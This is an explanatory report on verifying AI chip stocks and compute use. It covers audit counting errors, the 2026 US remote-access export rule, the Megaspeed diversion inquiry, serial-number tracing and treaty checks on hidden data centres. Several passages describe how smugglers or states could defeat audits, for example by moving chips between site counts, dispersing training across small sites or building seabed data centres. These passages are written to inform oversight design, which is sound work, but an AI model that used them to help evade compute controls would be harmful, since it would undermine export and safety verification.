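Suppose the 400 chips really are gone, so the company has 9,600. One team of auditors counts the chips at site 1 on Monday. On Tuesday the company trucks 400 of them to site 4, where the auditors count them again on Thursday. The auditors reach a total of 10,000 and report that nothing is missing.

Auditors can also undercount an honest company's chips. If the company moves 400 chips from site 4 to site 1 on Tuesday, the auditors miss them at both sites. They find 9,200 chips and report 800 missing, when only 400 are.

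Counting all four sites on the same day, with no shipments until the count ends, removes both errors. This takes four teams, and the sites may be in different countries.

Serial numbers are a cheaper safeguard. If auditors record every chip's serial number, the 400 they counted twice will appear twice in the list. Comparing the list with shipping records also shows which chips are missing, so investigators can recognise them if they turn up elsewhere. A number on a box or server is weaker evidence than one read from the chip itself, because someone may have removed the chips.

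Even a perfect count shows only which chips were present that day. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that smugglers installed chips in data centres outside China, waited for them to pass inspection, and then dismantled them and shipped them to China. A quick repeat check makes this riskier for smugglers. If 400 of the 10,000 chips disappear after the count, an auditor who returns without notice and asks to see 74 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing.

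### The rule of November 2026

A company in China can use a chip over the internet without importing it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, addressed this with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the sender knows that the centre gives companies from restricted countries, including China, more than a set amount of computing power.

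The limit is 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it has a TPP of about 16,000. The limit therefore equals about 750 H100s. It takes far fewer newer chips to reach the limit.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese company rents 300 H100s at each of three data centres. Each site supplies 4.8 million TPP, well below the limit, so an auditor who checked each site separately would find no violation. If the three are linked, they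 supply 14.4 million TPP together and exceed the limit by a fifth. Auditors therefore need to know how many chips each site has, how the sites' networks connect and which customers use them.

Counting the chips at a site doesn't show who uses them. A site with 5,000 H100s that rents 700 to Chinese companies is under the limit, while a site with 800 that rents them all to Chinese companies is over it. Chips rented through an intermediary also count, so the data centre's customer list may not be enough. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters must be able to show what checks a foreign data centre makes on its customers. If the centre won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knew about the restricted use.

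The National Law Review (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the data centre later starts supplying restricted customers above the limit. Centres that were already doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts computing power used only for systems that recommend products or content, if the company files a report.

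The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports listing the product, quantity, TPP, destination and date. These reports would give auditors a good starting figure for a stock count, but the National Law Review's list of required details doesn't include serial numbers.

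### What the rule abolished

The rule also ended the Data Center Validated End-User programme, which let BIS approve data centre operators in advance so that they could get chips more quickly. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), BIS planned a "thorough" review in which it might ask operators for details of their customers, technology security and other compliance procedures. The host country also had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe there.

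In January 2025, BIS split the programme in two. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, explains that companies from the United States and certain allies could get one authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere. Other companies needed authorisation for specified locations.

Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives January 15, 2026 as the start date for the baseline security duties in the data centre Validated End-User programme. But BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule containing those duties, so they may never have had much effect. A general Validated End-User programme remains. Without the data centre version, the security of foreign sites is likely to come up mainly in individual licence applications, which makes it harder to compare sites against one list of standards.

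### The Megaspeed count

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It rented capacity to the Chinese company Alibaba, and the US government had historically allowed such arrangements. Investigators are also examining whether some of its chips physically went to China. By early December 2026 their inquiries had not led to charges, according to The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?*.

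Suspicion grew partly because two counts didn't match. Trade records showed that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip used for AI) by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes both counts from Bloomberg's reporting.

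Timing may explain part of the gap. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported 17,544 of the chips in November 2025 alone. If Nvidia made its count before they arrived, they would account for about a third of the gap, leaving roughly 32,000 chips unexplained.

Storage may explain more of the gap. After Bloomberg asked about the gap, Nvidia went to separate Megaspeed warehouses. An Nvidia official said the main missing items, circuit boards with Blackwell chips, were there, but the official declined to say how many. By mid-December 2025, Nvidia was saying it had identified "substantially" all the products, according to *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. This may be right, but outsiders can't check it without a number.

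Several groups had already visited Megaspeed. The Arabic article *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, which draws on The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, reports the earliest visit in the table.

| When | Who visited | What they reportedly found |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | US Commerce official, in Malaysia | Chips still in their original boxes, but no conclusive proof that any went to China |
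| Before mid-May 2025 | Nvidia, in Malaysia | No evidence of diversion |
| June 2025 | Nvidia | Some boxes that Megaspeed seemed not to want inspected |
| June 24, 2025 | US Commerce agents, with Singapore police | No result reported |
| October 2025 | Nvidia | Compliance with US export rules |
| Late 2025 | Nvidia, at warehouses | Blackwell boards, number not given |
| 2026 | Indonesian police | Server racks but no GPUs |

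The visit on June 24, 2025 was a voluntary *end-use check*, in which officials confirm that an exported product is where it should be and that the buyer is using it as declared. The agents also interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive.

US officials worried that, as in the invented example, Megaspeed could ship the boxed chips elsewhere once the inspectors had left. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate on December 3, 2026 that Nvidia's team had the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Nvidia then stopped selling to the company, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). Huang's testimony explains why Nvidia became cautious, but it doesn't show what was in the boxes or where they went.

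Nvidia says the sales ban began in June 2025, but Megaspeed imported 17,544 chips five months later, in a $787 million shipment from one of Nvidia's assembly partners. Nvidia's general counsel indicated in testimony that the company "may not have communicated the sales block" to such partners. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, also reports that Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data centre operators, two of which said they held no Megaspeed hardware. This doesn't prove that Nvidia's list was wrong, because an operator might not know who owns the racks if another company sublets the space. A chip count at each site, with serial numbers, would settle whether the list was right.

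### What the Indonesian raid adds

Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary in 2026 at the request of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation. An anonymous senior government official said officers found racks that appeared never to have been unpacked or used, and no GPUs. The official also alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia and that much of it had then gone to China, possibly by private jet. Police declined to comment (The Straits Times, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026).

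Empty racks suggest that nobody installed chips in them, but they don't show where the chips are. The larger allegation comes from one anonymous source and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's catalogue. If Nvidia counted correctly and the chips have stayed where they were, at most 37% of the imports up to November 2025 could have gone to China. Chips may have moved since then.

Malaysia is also investigating. Its trade ministry said in late 2025 that it had no clear evidence of violations, but in November 2026 it was working with customs to find out whether anyone had re-exported chips that Megaspeed's subsidiary imported. Malaysia has required a permit to export such chips since July 2025, and the ministry has never given the subsidiary one, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Exports after that date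 would therefore have been illegal, but the ministry has not said that any took place.

### The denials and the official record

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says inspections and reviews by Nvidia and by US and Malaysian authorities found no evidence of illicit transfers, and that Bloomberg's reporting contained "misleading information and incorrect insinuations". It also says it has cooperated with BIS and takes US export law extremely seriously, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

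Huang told senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was doing so, and he promised to keep investigating. His statement is about what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if investigators later find that chips went to China.

On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, so sellers need a licence to supply it. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reported that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion. Such a risk is enough for a listing, so the decision isn't a finding that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

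The documents Reuters examined include contracts, orders and financing agreements worth $13.3 billion, but they do not show that anyone illegally shipped equipment to China, according to Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* (2026). That figure is nearly three times the $4.6 billion of imports in the trade records, so an auditor who started from the contracts would probably conclude that far more chips were missing than had arrived.

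The lack of charges is only weak evidence that nothing happened. People familiar with the case told reporters that BIS staff had to get approval before contacting Nvidia about it, and that the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work in late 2025. BIS responded that it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book", and Nvidia said it consults officials to answer their questions and share information, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. Singapore said it received only limited help from Washington with its own inquiry.

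Megaspeed announced in November 2026 that it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. A census could answer most of the open questions if it covers warehouses as well as data centres, counts the GPUs at every site on the same day, opens every box and checks serial numbers against import records. Because Megaspeed is paying for the census, investigators would also need the full list of serial numbers to repeat some of the checks themselves.

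### Tracing a server backwards

Investigators can also use serial numbers to trace a chip in the wrong country back to whoever sold it. In November 2026 Bloomberg found the serial number of a rack with 72 Blackwell chips in documents from a Shanghai loan for which a company had offered the rack as collateral. Shipping such a rack to China without a US licence was illegal. A public warranty database listed the maker as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought the rack but said it complies with the law, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The site has links to a former Megaspeed executive, but nobody has shown that the rack passed through Megaspeed.

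In another case, Bloomberg matched the serial numbers of 22 Dell servers at a Shanghai company to a sale Dell had made to Aperia, a cloud company in Singapore. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* reports that Aperia denies wrongdoing and that it is unclear how the servers reached China. The shipment date also matters because the servers contained H800 chips, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and could legally sell there until late 2023.

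These two traces depended on the companies that sold the equipment. Dell's sale could be matched through a person who knew about it, but the other search ended because Gigabyte did not respond. Regulators could avoid this problem by requiring sellers to record each item's serial number and next buyer, and to give both to investigators on request.

Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed's missing chips account for about 111,000 of these, so the total would fall by 39% if the planned census found them all. On the other hand, investigators probably miss many cases. Epoch AI allowed for both possibilities and estimated that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

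### Chips that report their location

Software could replace some of this counting by checking where chips are. A server in a known place requests a signed reply from a chip, as in attestation, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least 25 milliseconds, and a chip that answers a Singapore server in 10 milliseconds can't be in Shanghai. A slow reply proves little, because a busy network can also cause a delay.

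This method can tell countries apart but usually not two warehouses in the same city. It doesn't show who is using a chip, and it can't reach a chip without power. In the invented example, the 9,000 installed chips could respond, but the 600 in boxes and the 400 missing would not.

Huang said in his Senate statement that Nvidia had developed and deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad.

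*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The options include location checks and "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so a company could prepare for each visit. The department could fix this in its own rules by requiring inspections at short notice.

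The chip industry disputes whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman who fears that extra rules will push customers towards Chinese chips. But Nvidia privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the tracking requirements were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting in MIT Technology Review. Both statements could be fair, because timing replies from a few thousand chips is much easier than running a reliable system for millions.

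Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. If Congress passes the bill, the Commerce Department will have to decide how much to rely on signals from chips and how much on people counting them.

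## Compute sites that nobody declared

An audit score covers only the sites a government declares. Suppose a government declares 40 compute facilities and each one meets all 25 standards, for a score of 1,000 out of 1,000. If the government also runs a 41st facility in secret, the score stays the same. The audit covered about 98% of the sites, but if the secret one has as much computing power as the other 40 combined, the audit covered only half of the total computing power.

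### Iraq before and after 1991

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that checking declared sites can miss undeclared work. Through the 1980s, the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, most of it at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found nothing seriously wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors could easily miss this because the IAEA's rules limited routine visits to agreed points at declared facilities, and their job was to check that declared material was still there.

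After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to open any site that inspectors named. Within months, the inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, with help from a defector and foreign intelligence.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that countries can adopt on top of the ordinary inspection rules. A country that adopts it must tell the IAEA about more of its nuclear work, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. It must also let inspectors visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work. Only countries with the protocol in force can get the IAEA's broader conclusion about *all* their nuclear material.

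Of these powers, short-notice access would work much the same way for AI, but swabbing walls would be less useful. A swab can pick up particles of enriched uranium long after the work has stopped, whereas a room that once held AI chips keeps no trace of what they computed.

### Checking what is declared and ruling out the rest

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking an AI agreement into two parts. Inspectors have to check that each party's declarations about its large-scale computing are true and that the declared computing follows the rules. They also have to rule out undeclared large-scale computing, which could happen at a data centre missing from the list, or at a declared one, in a hidden room or during computing time that the operator didn't report.

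An agreement is about as strong as the weaker of its two checks, the one on declared sites and the one on hidden sites, because a careful violator chooses the route with the lower chance of getting caught. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of forbidden training runs at declared sites but only 20% at hidden ones. The violator would use a hidden site and face a 20% chance of detection, even if inspectors raised the rate at declared sites to 99%.

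Inspectors could look for hidden sites in several ways:

| Method | What it could reveal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Supply records | Chips that somebody made and sold but that are at no declared site | Resales and smuggling break the trail |
| Satellite images | Buildings with unusual cooling and power equipment | Small sites look ordinary |
| Power data | Heavy electricity use that never drops | Many factories use power the same way, and the utility has to cooperate |
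| Inspections of suspect sites | Whether a building contains chips | Somebody has to suspect the building first |
| Whistleblowers | Anything that enough people know about | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. They put more weight on whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence agencies and records that track each chip from the factory. They point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of finding them itself.

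Whistleblowers are much more likely to expose a secret project if it needs many people. If each of 300 people has a 1% chance of reporting the project, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 95%. With 30 people it is 26%. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, so a project of that kind would be hard to keep secret. But a government can choose loyal staff and watch them, which would lower each person's chance of reporting. Automation may also reduce the number of people a project needs.

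### How much computing power outsiders can locate

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, studied how small a hidden site must be for inspectors to probably miss it. They began with public information. By their account, the research group Epoch AI had located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips and had traced 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that owned them. They attribute 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

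Finding a chip's owner is much easier than finding the chip. A sales record may lead an inspector to a company's head office, but the company could have chips in a dozen countries.

The 15% is out of date. It seems to come from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put 13 large US sites at about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. The 20.2 million is a later total, and it also counts H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI has since located much more:

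| Date | Share of global AI computing power located |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | About 15% |
| March 31, 2026 | 26% (5.2 of 20.2 million H100-equivalents) |
| September 2026 | 44%, across 86 sites |
| December 3, 2026 | 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79% |

The March figure is from *Largest AI Data Center*, the September figure from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the December figure from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its list of sites.

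Few of the sites that Epoch AI added were secret. The share rose largely because the group looked harder and in more countries, using news reports, building permits and satellite images. While searching for a Meta data centre in Ohio, for example, its researchers found new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby by accident.

By Epoch AI's central estimate, more than half of the world's AI computing power is at places the group hasn't mapped. Most of it is probably at ordinary commercial sites that the local authorities know about. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites and mostly covers those that opened in 2024 or later, and it acknowledges that the many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot. An overseer with legal powers would do better because it could demand a list from every operator. Still, coverage is hard to state when the total is itself an estimate, as the wide range of 30% to 79%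 shows.

### Detection by size

Koopmanschap and Barten compared sites of different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat, so it needs cooling equipment that is unusual on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment similar to that of many ordinary commercial buildings. A site with 100 has no distinctive features visible to a satellite.

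Electricity records also become less useful for finding smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, which is about what 100 H100s need. An inspectorate that made 210 visits a year, the number the OPCW approved for industry in 2026, could visit every data centre above 10 megawatts in two to six years. Visiting every one above 0.1 megawatts would take 48 to 143 years, not counting other buildings that use similar amounts of electricity.

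The best direct evidence on finding data centres in satellite images comes from a classifier, a program that sorts images, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. A classifier that finds half of all small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time, so the result is good evidence that detection gets worse for small sites, but not that they can't be detected.

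False alarms also add to inspectors' work. If a classifier wrongly flags one ordinary building in 1,000, and a country has a million buildings large enough to check, inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 ordinary buildings, perhaps to find one hidden site. Checking the flagged buildings against power data or supply records would shorten the list.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier can find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. If a state is hiding its sites, they think inspectors can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to conceal.

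They also give a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden site. After tracing as many chips as possible to their owners, about a million would remain unaccounted for, so no hidden site could have more than that. This excludes very little, because the largest known AI data centre by computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would fit under the ceiling.

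Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on one piece of public research. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. They describe their estimates for deliberately hidden sites as especially uncertain. They also considered only what is technically possible, so a lack of legal powers could stop inspectors well before they reach the technical limits.

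*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) largely agrees about satellites and power data, but it rates supply records and whistleblower programmes as very useful for international checks on clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents. That seems optimistic for whistleblowers, since a 16-chip cluster may need only two or three people. Supply records are more promising at that size, because even a small cluster needs chips that somebody made and sold.

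### Training spread over many small sites

These sizes matter less if a developer can divide the work. Training a model takes roughly the same number of calculations whether 10,000 chips work in one building or 100 chips work in each of 100 buildings. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers have usually put them close together. But researchers have been finding ways to train with less communication, and Baker and colleagues describe training across many smaller clusters as increasingly successful. If this works well enough, inspectors who want to stop a 10,000-chip project may have to find sites with 100 chips.

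Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of finding one large site and a 2% chance of finding each of 100 small ones. Finding the large site would end the project. Their chance of finding at least one small site is almost as high, at 87%, but on average they would find only two, and the other 98 could carry on. The sites they find may lead them to others through shared staff, suppliers and network connections.

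Even without dividing the work, a patient developer may need only a small site. Scher and colleagues propose a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They estimate that 10,000 H100s would reach that limit in a little over a day, 1,000 in 12 days, 100 in 117 days and 16 in two years.

The necessary size also falls every year as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three, which is below the size that satellites can reliably find.

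Some methods work better than satellite images when training is dispersed. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programmes and records of each chip's movements to keep working, since a project with many sites still has to obtain chips and probably needs more people. Their conclusion about chips assumes that developers use specialised AI chips. Ordinary consumer electronics would be much harder to track.

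### Data centres under the sea

Some researchers worry that a state could hide a data centre on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether this could work for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. It concludes that power and cooling would be feasible, but maintenance would be a severe problem.

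Large training clusters break down often. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Technicians on land can replace a cable by hand, but operators of an underwater cluster would have to raise the equipment or install a lot of spare capacity in advance.

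Existing underwater data centres use far less power than the 150 to 200 megawatts that Teague and colleagues estimate for the training run. Microsoft ran 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland for two years. Fewer than 1% failed, but Microsoft dropped the project in 2024. A partly submerged Chinese site off Shanghai was using 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

They conclude that such a site is possible in principle but probably much harder to build than a hidden one on land, so it would make sense only for a state that cares more about secrecy than cost. Inspectors would have the best chance of noticing it during construction and repairs, because only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables the site needs, and commercial ships broadcast their positions. The site would be much harder to detect once it was running, so the verifier would have to be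 watching before the work began.

### Moving chips into a few monitored sites

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would reduce the problem by limiting where chips can be. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, requires every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Smaller clusters would move into shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely.

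Each government would keep a register of its chips, listing their type, number, location and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. The government would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so a company couldn't explain missing chips by saying it had thrown them away.

The draft's main advantage is that an undeclared cluster becomes a violation in itself, so inspectors who found 500 chips in a warehouse wouldn't have to prove what the chips had been computing. The draft starts with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and hold most of the chips. Inspectors would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest would take up to two years. But the treaty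 text gives governments 120 days to move everything, so one of the two timetables would have to change.

Under this plan, each government would round up the chips in its own territory, so one with a secret programme could leave out its own sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and rely on intelligence agencies and *challenge inspections*, which are visits that one country requests because it suspects another.

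The treaty would have major drawbacks. Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean giving up useful AI abilities, hurting industry and financial markets, ending the US lead and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. Governments could also misuse the power to monitor computing and researchers. Scher and colleagues consider all of this better than the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI, so the case for the full treaty is much weaker for anyone who thinks that risk is small. They also concede that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

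Governments might object to handing over a list of their most valuable data centres, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, which were at least as tempting to attack.

### Tracking chips from the factory

An overseer could also follow every new chip from the factory to a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production as a last resort. Tracking chips also depends much less on the size of a hidden site, because each chip has its own record.

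Tracking would give auditors a starting count for reconciling a whole country's chips. At that scale, even a small gap can matter. If auditors couldn't account for 3% of 1,000,000 chips, the missing 30,000 would fill three sites of 10,000 each. Auditors should therefore publish the number of unexplained chips next to the score for the declared sites, because "97% accounted for" makes the gap sound harmless.

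Checking the records means inspecting many individual chips. To be 95% confident that fewer than 10,000 chips are missing from a stock of 20 million, auditors would have to pick about 6,000 serial numbers at random and find every one of those chips, by the same arithmetic as for clean site visits. To be equally confident that fewer than 1,000 are missing, the sample would have to be about 60,000 chips. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips and perhaps exempting people who own only a few.

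The largest gap is the chips that already exist, since nobody recorded where each of them went. Scher and colleagues want governments to find these chips even if new ones soon outnumber them, because a million untracked chips can train the same model whether they are 5% of the world's stock or 1%. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of who owns the chips it groups under "Other", according to the *Methodology* for its chip ownership estimates, so the search would be slow.

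Tracking would also need Taiwan's cooperation, but Taiwan can't easily join treaties. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Their proposal would halt production of AI chips at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor, which chip companies would surely resist. Existing rules are far weaker, since the monthly reports under the US export rule of November 2026 apparently leave out serial numbers.

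### A standing inspectorate

Someone would have to inspect the sites. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, June 2026) examines 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties. Agreements between two countries nearly always had the two sides inspect each other. Agreements among many countries used inspectors from an international organisation 47% of the time, compared with 5% for two-country agreements. Mutual inspections are hard to organise among many countries, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

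They propose a new organisation with three kinds of work:

- It would constantly watch power-grid data, chip exports, patterns in the use of cloud computing and whatever data companies volunteered.
- Its inspectors would visit sites when something looked wrong or a country asked, and would routinely visit the largest sites.
- Certain unusual results would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without any country having to make an accusation.

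The automatic trigger is the most original part of the plan. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that countries have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows these inspections, but no country has ever requested one.

Their analysis, from a two-day research event, describes what past treaties did but not how well the inspections worked. They also list three ways AI is harder to inspect than weapons. First, the same chips can train a medical model or a tool for cyberattacks, so inspectors would have to judge what a system can do as well as whether the chips are there. Second, AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need constant revision. Third, inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3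 million.

Pay looks like the easiest of these problems to solve. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and paying that many people $500,000 a year each would cost $50 million a year. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that building one gigawatt of AI computing capacity costs about $38 billion.

False alarms may be a more serious problem. Suppose the network watched 1,325 data centres, the high estimate for those above 10 megawatts, and each had a 1% chance of triggering an inspection by mistake in any month. The network would then trigger about 160 unnecessary inspections a year. An organisation that could carry out 210 inspections a year, the OPCW's number for industry, would have about 50 left for everything else, including the sites too small for the network to notice. A less sensitive trigger would leave more time for those visits, but the network would be more likely to miss a real violation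 at a large site.
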